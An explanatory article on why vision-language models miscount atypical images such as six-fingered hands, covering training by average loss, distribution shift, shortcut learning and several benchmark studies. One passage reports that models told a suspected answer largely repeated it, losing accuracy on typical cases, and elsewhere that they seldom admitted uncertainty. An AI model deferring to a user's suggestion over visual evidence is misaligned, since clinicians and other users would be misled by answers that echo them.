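# Why image recognition models fail on atypical inputs, from six-fingered hands to stick figures

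## How image recognition models learn and what makes an input atypical

Image recognition models take a picture and output information about it, such as the name of an object, the position of a person's joints or the answer to a question. They work well on most of the pictures that people give them, but fail on some that people find easy, such as a photograph of a hand with six fingers. Many models give the number of fingers as five. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) showed such hands to current systems and recorded that answer in 74% of cases.

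An image of a six-fingered hand is an atypical input, meaning one that is rare in or absent from the collection of images a model learned from. The kinds of images in that collection, and how often each occurs, make up the model's training distribution. The training process explains why rarity matters even for a task as simple as counting to six.

### Training by average loss

The simplest image recognition model is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. Its developers start with a large set of images that people have labelled. The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and for each image it outputs a probability for every label. A second function, the loss, turns that output into a penalty. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 if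 that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

The training program works through the images in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many passes this drives down the average

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label, ℓ the loss and n the number of images. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains. It stands in for a quantity that nobody can compute, the expected loss over the whole population of images from which the training set came. Developers then check the model on a test set, usually images that they held back at random from the same collection. A good score there means that the model copes with new pictures of the same kinds in the same proportions.

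Every image has the same weight in this average. The formula also doesn't specify how the model should arrive at a label, so a model that counts fingers and one that recognises "hand" and outputs "five" have the same loss on every ordinary hand.

### Classifiers, trackers and vision-language models

Classifiers are the oldest of the three kinds of system that matter here. A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, and it returns the one with the highest probability. A classifier for hands might have the labels "four fingers", "five fingers" and "six fingers".

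A body or hand tracker returns the positions of keypoints, such as a fingertip or an elbow, rather than a name for what the image shows. Its loss grows with the distance between the predicted and annotated positions. *MediaPipe Hands* (Zhang, Bazarevsky and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google tracker that runs on phones and works in two steps. A first model finds the palm, because a rigid palm is easier to locate than a hand with moving fingers. A second model takes the cropped image and outputs 21 keypoints, a probability that a hand is present, and a left-or-right label. Zhang and colleagues trained the keypoint model on about 16,000 real photographs, 10,000 of them from only 30 people, and on 100,000 images rendered from a commercial 3D model of a hand.

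A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides it into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through layers where each can take in information from the others. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and an averaging step then reduces these to 256 image tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so in a photograph of a whole person two neighbouring fingers can easily fall inside one square.

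Another small network, the projector, converts the image tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the words of the question as a single sequence (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*). It produces the answer one piece of a word at a time.

Training a VLM also means lowering an average loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, over triples of image, question and answer. The language model is normally trained on text alone first. For Qwen3-VL, a family of VLMs from Alibaba, the developers then trained only the joining layers, on 67 billion tokens, and after that all the parts together on about a trillion more, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Lee and colleagues kept both the encoder and the language model fixed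 and trained only the projector between them. As a control, they removed the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about pictures. Their largest system still answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, against 56.8% with the images and about 12% for random guessing. Some of that 42.3% must come from questions whose text gives the answer away, but it is a fair indication of how much a language model can supply on its own. A model's prior is the answer it would tend to give without the details of the image, which for the number of fingers on a hand is five.

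### The case of 100,000 hands

Suppose a training set holds 100,000 photographs of hands, and 100 of them show six fingers. One model answers "five" for every photograph. Another counts the fingers and makes a mistake 1% of the time, however many fingers the hand has.

| Model | 99,900 five-fingered hands | 100 six-fingered hands | All hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "five" | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
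| Counts, with 1% errors | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The model that does not count has higher average accuracy, with 100 mistakes compared with the counting model's 1,000. The counting model would be more accurate only if its error rate were below 0.1%, the share of six-fingered hands in the set. The model that does not count also has a lower cross-entropy loss. If it assigns a probability of 99.9% to "five" and 0.1% to "six" for every picture, its average loss is about 0.008. If the counting model assigns 99% to its own count and 1% to the alternative, its average loss is about 0.056.

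Combining a count with a prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model contains a counter that is right 99 times in 100, and that it miscounts five fingers only as six. Among 100,000 hands, of which 100 have six fingers and the rest have five, it will count six fingers on 99 of the six-fingered hands and 999 of the others. Only 9% of the hands with a count of six actually have six fingers, so a model trained to maximise average accuracy does best to overrule the counter and answer "five".

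The rate of 1 in 1,000 is a round number, used to keep the arithmetic easy. Mayer and colleagues give a range of about 1 in 800 to 1 in 2,700 births for polydactyly, the medical term for extra fingers or toes. They took it from Bubshait's *A review of polydactyly and its inheritance* (2022), which reports 0.37 to 1.2 cases per 1,000 live births, depending on the population. *Epidemiology of congenital polydactyly and syndactyly in Hunan Province, China* reports a wider range of 0.3 to 3.6 per 1,000 for hands and feet together. These are all rates per birth, and the share of six-fingered hands among photographs on the internet could be quite different. At 1 in 2,700, the counting model would need an error rate below 0.04% to do better.

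### Risk in training and risk in use

The same point has a general form. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution of images that the model meets in use. The risk of a model f under each is its expected loss there:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Training lowers the first and users experience the second. A difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, let r₅ and r₆ be a model's error rates on five-fingered and six-fingered hands, and let six-fingered hands make up a share a of P and a share b of Q. Then

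R_P = (1 − a) · r₅ + a · r₆

R_Q = (1 − b) · r₅ + b · r₆

If a is 0.001, getting every six-fingered hand wrong adds only 0.001 to a model's risk under P. If half of the hands the model sees in use have six fingers, the same failure adds 0.5 to its risk under Q. If a is zero, r₆ drops out of the first equation, so two models can have the same risk under P even if one is always right about six-fingered hands and the other is always wrong.

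So low risk under P guarantees something about Q only if we assume the two are related. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but all the labels swap, so every cat now counts as a dog, and the change can't be detected from the pictures alone.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Shortcuts are one common way for a model to have low risk under P but high risk under Q. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing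 when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training images equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and the data gave no reason to choose shape, the rule people had in mind.

Their examples from real systems include a classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them and others that relied on an object's texture, which matters for line drawings. The idea was already known in 2020, and Geirhos and colleagues list older names for it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Their paper predates today's VLMs. "Every hand has five fingers" fits the definition loosely, because it is wrong for one training image in a thousand, while the location rule was wrong for none.

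### Three ways for the distribution to shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what stays the same. In covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and label does not. For example, a company might train a model to count fingers on bare hands, then install it in a factory where everyone wears thick gloves. A gloved hand with five fingers still has the label "five", but the model was not trained on gloved hands.

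Label shift occurs when the labels change in frequency but the images belonging to each label look as they did before. A clinic for congenital hand conditions would be an example if, say, a quarter of its patients had six fingers and their hands looked like the six-fingered hands in the training set. The clinic would also meet the definition of covariate shift, because the image determines the finger count. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the two can coincide in such cases and recommends treating them as label shift, since labels are much simpler objects than images. The standard correction estimates the new label frequencies from the model's answers, using a table of how often it confuses each label with every other. This fails for a model that always answers "five", because it gives the same answers in the clinic as anywhere else.

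The relation between image and label can also change, which the textbook calls concept shift. Bubshait describes extra digits ranging from small skin tags to fully formed, working fingers. One hospital's annotators might label a hand with a skin tag "five", while another's might label the same photograph "six". Developers need labelled examples from both hospitals to find such a change. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) leaves concept shift aside for this reason.

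### What reweighting can repair

For covariate shift there is a well-known remedy. Shimodaira proposed it in 2000, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). Developers multiply the loss on each training image by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The weighted average over training images then equals the risk in use. In the example of 100,000 hands, if half of the hands in use will have six fingers, each six-fingered photograph gets a weight of 500 and each five-fingered one a weight of about 0.5. The weighted error of the model that always answers "five" rises to 50%, while that of the counting model stays at 1%. Training on the weighted loss would therefore favour counting.

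However, 100 photographs then carry half of the total weight, so any oddity among them, such as a few bad labels or one patient who appears ten times, has a large effect on the result. Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, and the textbook suggests capping them. Both methods make training more stable but move it partway back towards the original average.

None of this works if the training set contains no six-fingered hands, because P(x) is then zero, the weight is infinite, and there is no photograph to apply it to. *Dive into Deep Learning* states that every example that can appear in use must have had a nonzero probability of appearing in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) makes the related theoretical point that where the images in use lie outside the range of the training images, every relation between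 image and label is equally consistent with the training distribution.

One proposal is to match each image in use with nearby training images and measure how far the labels of the matched images differ. This gives a bound on the error in use, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly as the image changes. The bound would probably give little reassurance for hands, because the training image closest to a six-fingered hand is likely to be a five-fingered hand in the same pose, and its label would be wrong for the six-fingered one.

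### Rare, absent or impossible to express

People often describe all failures on unusual images as a lack of data. That runs together three situations that call for different repairs.

The input may be rare but present in training, like the 100 hands in 100,000. Such images have little influence on the average, so developers can weight them more heavily or show them more often, though they do not always want to. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes real-world things as following a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Its developers sampled the prominent ones more heavily and included the obscure ones in smaller proportions to keep coverage broad. They also looked for parts of their image collection with thin coverage and added material there.

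The input may be absent from training. There are then no examples to weight, and the answer depends on how the model applies what it learned to a new kind of picture. A model that had learned to count would handle six fingers correctly without ever having seen an example, but one that had learned to match the outline of a hand would not. Developers can collect or generate the missing images, or build the model so that it cannot learn some wrong rules. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons.

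A model may also fail because its output format cannot represent the correct answer. A classifier whose labels stop at "five fingers" cannot output six, and a hand tracker with 21 fixed keypoints has no slot for a sixth fingertip. More photographs of six-fingered hands would not help either system until its developers changed the format, because annotators would have no way to record the extra finger.

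A VLM can write the word "six", so its output format does not explain why it answers "five" for a six-fingered hand. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether such hands were rare or absent in its training data. Mayer and colleagues took their test images from public sources, and they acknowledge that some of the models may have trained on them.

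## What models answer when a hand has six fingers

Mayer and colleagues built the test behind the 74% figure, AdversarialAnatomyBench, from medical images of real patients. Half of its 200 images show a rare anatomical variant, such as an extra finger, two kidneys fused into one, or a heart that points to the right side of the chest. The other half show ordinary anatomy. The images are photographs, X-rays, ultrasounds and several kinds of scan.

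A team of clinicians and data scientists wrote 34 questions with short answers, such as how many fingers a hand has. Each question is paired with both typical and atypical images, and the right answer for an atypical image is never the usual one. A model that ignored the images and always gave the usual answer would get every typical image right and every atypical image wrong, like the model that answers "five" for all 100,000 hands.

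### Results on patients with unusual anatomy

Mayer and colleagues tested 25 VLMs on the questions, including four built for medical use. Mean accuracy was 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions.

| | Accuracy, typical images | Accuracy, atypical images | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (mean) | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
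| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

The bias rate is the share of atypical images on which a model gives the answer that would be right for a typical one, such as "two kidneys" for a patient with a single fused kidney. GPT-5 scored best of the 25 models on atypical images, but its accuracy on them was still 36 percentage points lower than on typical images, a relative drop of 45%.

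Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than any other model on typical images and came close to the students, but it was wrong on three out of four atypical images. A hospital that tested only typical cases would have chosen it. Tests that follow the natural mix of patients would hardly expose this weakness, because atypical images are too rare to affect the average.

A small gap between the two scores can mean that a model is poor at both kinds of image. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored 43.9% on typical images and 37.0% on atypical ones. MedGemma 4B, which has the same architecture but further medical training, scored 69.9% on typical images and 33.0% on atypical ones. This suggests that it learned a lot about ordinary anatomy from the medical training but little about reading unusual pictures.

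The models gave the usual answer even more often for some other organs than for fingers. They answered "two" for 96% of the patients with a fused kidney and for 84% of those with an extra ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder. Judging by the number of image pairs in the paper's supplement, only 14 atypical images show fingers or toes, so a few easier or harder photographs could have noticeably changed the 74% figure for fingers. The results for the other organs still make it hard to doubt that the models err toward the usual answer.

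Mayer and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. They ran the test five times with each of three models, and the gap stayed about the same. They then lowered the resolution and contrast of all the images and added noise, at three strengths. This should have narrowed the gap if the atypical images had just been of worse quality, but it did not.

### Larger models, other prompts and more reasoning

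Model size made almost no difference to accuracy on atypical images. Mayer and colleagues compared five Qwen3-VL models, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.

Changing the prompt helped a little. When Mayer and colleagues warned eight models that an image might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy, seven gained 4 to 14 points on atypical images and one lost 6. Telling a model to act as a medical expert and ignore population biases brought no improvement. They tried nine more wordings on three of the models, and none closed the gap between typical and atypical images. One told the model to describe the image before answering, and another told it to reason in German, in case its bias came from English text. Showing these three models two solved examples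 of the same question, one typical and one atypical, didn't close the gap either.

One prompt did have a large effect. Mayer and colleagues told the models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, supplied an atypical answer, and asked them to answer differently only if they had direct visual evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images, where the supplied answer was correct, and fell from 80% to 42% on typical images, where it was wrong. Accuracy changed by similar amounts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about 10 points in each direction for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

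The prompt contained the answer, so the gain on atypical images isn't evidence of better perception. The loss on typical images is more informative, although a model that defers to its user is partly following the prompt. The loss suggests that if a doctor mentions a suspected condition in the question, the model may simply repeat it.

More reasoning did little to change accuracy on atypical images. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and some let the user set how much. Mayer and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at three settings each, and no model's accuracy on atypical images changed by more than 4 points. GPT-5 scored 42.9%, 43.9% and 43.0% on these images at the low, medium and high settings, while its accuracy on typical images rose from 78.9% to 84.9%.

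They also had two models draw a box around every instance of the thing in question, such as each finger, and counted the boxes. On the counting questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones. The largest Qwen3-VL did so for 57.5% and 18.0%.

The models were allowed to answer "Unsure" but rarely did. They got most of the atypical images wrong, yet answered "Unsure" for 2.5% of them on average, compared with 3.1% of typical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never gave that answer.

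High accuracy on atypical images can also be misleading. Mayer and colleagues wrote two-option questions about treatment for 70 of the images. For one question, the model had to use an ultrasound image showing how many babies to expect to decide whether a single resuscitation team was enough for the delivery. GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the atypical images but only 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to pick the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. Mayer and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because they often knew nothing about the patient beyond the main finding.

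### Generated hands with a sixth finger

An image generator can make nearly identical pictures of a hand with and without a sixth finger, a pair that a hospital archive cannot supply. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair is a counterfactual image, in which one familiar fact is false, and the other is as similar as possible but ordinary. A hundred pairs concern counting and include six-fingered hands and animals with extra legs. The rest concern relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat, or attributes, such as a blue banana. Human reviewers confirmed that each oddity was clear and central to the picture.

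Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4. They asked one yes/no question and one four-option question about each picture. The four options always included the correct answers for both pictures in the pair.

On the 100 counting pairs, with four answer options, GPT-5.4 was right on 90 of the ordinary pictures and 48 of the counterfactual ones. On 28 of the 52 counterfactual pictures it got wrong, it chose the answer for the ordinary picture.

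- Accuracy drop: 90 − 48 = 42 points
- Relative prior dependency, the drop as a share of ordinary accuracy: 42 / 90 = 46.7%
- Commonsense collapse rate, the share of errors that match the ordinary answer: 28 / 52 = 53.8%

The bias rate that Mayer and colleagues use has all the atypical images in its denominator, so here it would be 28%.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.4 on the counterfactual counting pictures, 47%. But 42 of its 53 errors matched the ordinary answer, compared with 28 of 52 for GPT-5.4. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's errors were other wrong numbers, which a strong expectation of the usual count does not explain. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would give the ordinary answer in about a third of its errors, so both models were still biased towards it.

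Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, scoring 79% on the counterfactual counting pictures and 80% on the ordinary ones. That result is much better than the other models', though most of them scored higher on the ordinary pictures. Averaged over all eight models and all 300 pairs, accuracy with four options was 66.9% on counterfactual pictures, about 25 points lower than on ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues rank counting body parts among the hardest tasks in the set. GPT-5.4 scored lowest in this area in both question formats.

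They also published the answers of five Qwen3-VL reasoning models for one pair of pictures. In the counterfactual picture, a person holds up both hands, and the right hand has six fingers. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each hand had five fingers, as opposed to five on the left and six on the right. All five models answered "yes" for both pictures. In their reasoning for the counterfactual picture, some of them listed the thumb, index, middle, ring and little fingers, which makes five entries however many fingers the hand has, and concluded that there were five.

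With four options, only the model with 32 billion parameters chose the correct answer for the six-fingered hand. It gave the same answer for the ordinary hands, so it may not have detected the extra finger. The wording was part of the problem, because the question was "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" even for the ordinary picture, where the correct option was that both hands have five fingers.

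The yes/no questions have a different weakness. Chen and colleagues asked the same question about both pictures, and in their published examples the correct answer was "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the counterfactual one. A bias towards answering "no" would therefore raise a model's score on counterfactual pictures and lower it on ordinary ones. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on counterfactual counting pictures (96%) than on ordinary ones (87%) in this format.

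The effects of model size and reasoning partly differ from those found for medical images. In the standard version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on counterfactual pictures across both question formats rose from 36.2% at 2 billion parameters to 50.8% at 32 billion. The reasoning version did better at every size, scoring 53.2% at the smallest and 58.4% at the largest.

The findings on reasoning are easier to reconcile because Mayer and colleagues changed how much a reasoning model wrote, whereas Chen and colleagues compared models with different training. The disagreement about size is harder to explain because both groups used the same model family. One possible explanation is that larger models are better at checking a specific suggestion. The questions in CDH-Bench mention the unusual answer, and the questions about patients do not.

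### Animals with an extra leg

Both tests followed *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), from which Mayer and colleagues took the bias rate. Vo and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of 91 well-known animals and then add one leg to each, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People reviewed the pictures and rejected any that were poor or debatable. To avoid hinting at the answer, the researchers asked models "How many legs does this animal have?" or told them to count the legs.

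Vo and colleagues used six other groups of images. For example, they added a stripe to the Adidas logo and removed stars from national flags or single pieces from chessboards. They did not use images of hands.

Vo and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five answered correctly on every unaltered picture, so they could identify the subjects and give the usual counts. On the altered pictures, mean accuracy across the seven groups was 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers matched what the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or, in one group, from the pattern around the altered part.

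| Group | Mean accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| National flags | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% |

The overall mean slightly overstates the models' accuracy, because the questions about optical illusions had two possible answers and guessing would get about 50% of them right. Mean accuracy on the other six groups is 11.4%.

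The models may fail on logos partly because the logos are small. They scored 17.6% on shoes and 0.4% on cars, where the logo takes up much less of the picture. Size is a less plausible explanation for their failure on a dog's fifth leg. Vo and colleagues tried each image at three sizes and found little difference.

The models also answered yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Their accuracy was 100% on original pictures and 25.1% on altered ones. The eight models in CDH-Bench averaged 75.2% on yes/no questions about counterfactual pictures. Those models were newer, but their questions also stated the alternative, such as six wings on a chicken, so the newer models have probably improved less than these figures suggest.

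Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.7% overall. It answered correctly for 84.7% of the chess pieces but only 4.8% of the animals. A model can evidently improve on one kind of altered picture while barely improving on another. *CounterCount* (2026) is also about how prior knowledge affects counting.

Prompts meant to help the models made little difference here too. Telling them to rely only on what was visible raised mean accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Removing the pictures' backgrounds helped more, raising accuracy to 38.1%.

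Solved examples helped GPT-4.1 but hardly helped another model. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labeled, before asking about a new picture. Its accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. It reached 60.8% when they also gave stronger assurances about the labels and hinted that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

The same steps raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, from 0.2% to 1.8% and then to 8.3%. Some of its replies included doubts about whether the labels were correct. The hint removed most of the bias toward the usual number of legs. With it, o4-mini gave that number only 13% of the time, but almost four in five answers were neither the usual number nor the right one.

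On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning grew longer, then declined as it grew longer still. Vo and colleagues also ran o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write code to crop and enlarge pictures. It used these tools on only about 30% of the questions, and its accuracy over all questions was 25.1%, compared with 23.2% without tools. It scored 51.6% on the questions where it used them, though those questions may have been easier for it. On animals, it was right only 8.3% of the time even when it used the tools.

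Models trained to point at objects did best on the altered animals. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, has a mode that counts objects by outputting a position for each one it finds. It was right on 74.4% of the animals. Molmo-72B, a larger model that determines whether to point on each question, was right on 48.9% overall and on 90.1% when it pointed, so the extra legs were clear enough for a model to count.

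This seems to conflict with the poor results for boxes on the medical images. Training may explain the difference, since Mayer and colleagues used general models and merely asked for boxes in the prompt. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It covers nine models that could mark objects as they did ordinary counting. On photographs with few objects, four of them improved, but the gain was statistically reliable only for Qwen3-VL-32B, which went from 65.6% to 78.9%.

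### Informal trials in August 2026

More recent models may do better, but the evidence is anecdotal. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, an August 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, reports that the latest GPT and Gemini models correctly counted the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand, but Anthropic's Fable 5 did not. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had all failed on the same picture a year earlier.

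In the comments on AGI Friday, the blogger then described repeated trials with Anthropic's models, each in a new private window.

| Model | Correct answers | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Fable | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku | 0 | 3 |

When the blogger asked the models that were wrong to count systematically, all but Sol, a model from OpenAI, repeated their answers. Sol corrected its answer after the request, three times in a row.

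Other attempts gave different results. A reader reported that Fable 5 counted correctly at every level of reasoning effort. When the blogger switched between four Anthropic models in one long conversation, ten of the eleven replies were "five", including one from Opus 5. The only "six" came from Haiku, after the blogger had told it that all the earlier answers were wrong. Haiku could have changed its answer because of that hint, without detecting a sixth finger, and it went back to "five" the next time.

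There were only a few trials, and they all used the same picture. A model that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The picture had also been online for a year, so some models may have been trained on it.

The variation between sessions is still surprising, because when Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions five times each, the most common answer accounted for about 93% of the replies. Earlier messages in the long conversation probably influenced the later answers there, but they cannot explain why two people got opposite results from Fable 5 in private windows.

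### Are these trick images?

One objection is that these pictures are designed to fool the models. Dogs with five legs are very rare, so the answer "four" is right for nearly every dog. A generated picture can also contain mistakes that its makers missed. Chen and colleagues' question about what is unusual in an ordinary pair of hands is surely confusing. It is hard to tell how often their questions are confusing, because they report no accuracy figures for people on their pictures.

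The objection applies less to Vo and colleagues, who did test people. Under time limits, their participants scored between about 45% and 96%, and could count the altered animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Even the bottom of that range is well above the models' average of 17%.

AdversarialAnatomyBench contains photographs and X-rays of real patients, and a surgeon planning an operation on a six-fingered hand needs to know how many fingers it has. Medical students answered most of the questions correctly, but their average covers all the variants, many of which require more medical knowledge than counting fingers does.

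The students also scored 8 points lower on the atypical images. About 69% of their mistakes on those images were the typical answer, compared with 88% of GPT-5's. People evidently have the same bias to some extent, but the students made far fewer mistakes.

The students may have had an advantage because half of the pictures showed something unusual, and anyone who worked through the set would soon notice and start to look for oddities. A model that receives each picture separately cannot notice this pattern. The prompt that warned of rare anatomy gave the models similar information, but it raised their accuracy on atypical images by at most 14 points. Without the warning, GPT-5 had been 39 points behind the students.

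## Why models answer five when they see six fingers

A VLM could lose track of a sixth finger in the vision encoder, in the language model or when it writes the answer, which gives three possible explanations:

- The vision encoder loses the extra finger, so the language model receives something close to an ordinary hand.
- The encoder passes the finger on, but the prior of five outweighs it.
- The model contains the correct count but does not turn it into the right number word.

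Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by wrong answers alone, because each allows for the answer "five". A language model that receives no trace of the extra finger can rely only on its prior, and one that cannot put a count into words may give a common answer instead. Researchers therefore examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, or change one stage and record the effect on the answer. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the number of fingers, from the activations alone.

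| Test | If the encoder loses the finger | If the prior outweighs it | If the count does not reach the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the extra finger on the encoder's output | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probability of "six" compared with "seven" or "one" | About the same | Higher | Could be either |
| Warning that the hand may be unusual | Little effect | Large effect | Little effect |
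| Counting six coins on a table | Correct if the coins are easy to tell apart | Correct | Often wrong |

### When it is reasonable to rely on a prior

Relying on a prior is not a mistake in itself. Bayes' rule gives the odds of six fingers against five once the image is known:

P(six | image) / P(five | image) = [P(image | six) / P(image | five)] × [P(six) / P(five)]

The ratio in the first brackets is the strength of the visual evidence, or how much better the image fits a six-fingered hand than a five-fingered one. The ratio in the second is the prior odds. If one hand in 1,000 has six fingers and the others have five, the prior odds are 999 to 1 against six.

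| Visual evidence in favour of six | Odds of six against five | Probability of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |

The second row is close to the earlier example of 100,000 hands, where the counter provided 99-to-1 evidence. For a blurred photograph of a hand, "five" is usually the best answer even if the outline suggests a different number.

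The right prior depends on the setting. In a test where half of the hands have six fingers, the prior odds are even, and evidence that favors six by 100 to 1 makes six 99% likely. A warning should also change the prior. If it cut the odds against six from 999 to 1 down to 9 to 1, the same evidence would make six 92% likely.

Evidence from independent looks multiplies, so two looks that each provide 100-to-1 evidence together provide 10,000-to-1 evidence. A person who is unsure can look at the hand again from closer up, but a VLM that writes a longer chain of reasoning still works from the same image tokens, so a second count will repeat any error the encoder made. This may partly explain why more reasoning helped so little on the atypical images in AdversarialAnatomyBench.

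People answer such questions almost perfectly, which suggests that the pixels carry strong evidence, but the encoder can weaken it. If evidence of 10,000 to 1 in the pixels shrinks to 10 to 1 in the image tokens, "five" becomes the sensible answer for the language model, with a probability of 99%. So the first two explanations differ in degree, depending on how much of the evidence gets through the encoder.

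### Ordinary and altered pictures of 379 subjects

The dataset *CounterCount*, released in May 2026 and since revised, contains 554 pairs of images. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one part so that it differed from the usual number, as in a hand with seven fingers, a car with six wheels or a giraffe with five heads. The developers checked every pair and regenerated the ones that failed. They kept most counts small to limit the effect of plain difficulty with counting.

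Sixteen vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions with four options, which included the correct number and the usual one. The models' mean accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did better on the altered images, at 64.6%.

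The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual count made up 77% of the errors, far more than the one-third expected by chance. The results hardly changed when the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing an option.

The researchers argue that poor counting would have scattered the errors over different numbers, so the models must favour prior knowledge over visual evidence. Their case against poor counting is convincing, but their conclusion leaves out the possibility that the encoder loses the extra part. The language model would then also give the usual count, with no visual evidence to override.

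The human scores also need careful interpretation, because each is the majority answer of 25 people, and a majority can be much more accurate than its members. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect alterations. But individual people did almost as well on Vo and colleagues' altered animals, so the pictures probably still contain strong evidence.

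Removing a part misled the models much more often than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of the images with a part removed, such as a cat with three legs, and for 22–36% of those with a part added. The researchers suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. A related explanation follows from Bayes' rule. An ordinary cat could not appear with five legs, but when a photograph shows only three, the fourth is usually hidden behind another. A model trained on ordinary photographs would therefore learn to treat a missing leg as weak evidence that the cat has only three.

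Accuracy on altered images also fell as the number of parts rose, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall in this way, as one would expect if the models often recalled the number of parts in those images instead of counting them. A six-fingered hand is easier to count correctly because it has an added part, but harder because the count is fairly high.

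Accuracy also varied with the type of object. For altered insects and other crawling animals, mean accuracy was 20%, and 73% of the answers gave the usual count. For altered buildings, mean accuracy was 82%, and 9% of the answers gave the usual count. The prior for buildings is presumably weaker, because a cottage with three chimneys is uncommon but quite possible. The two groups also differ in their numbers of parts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prior.

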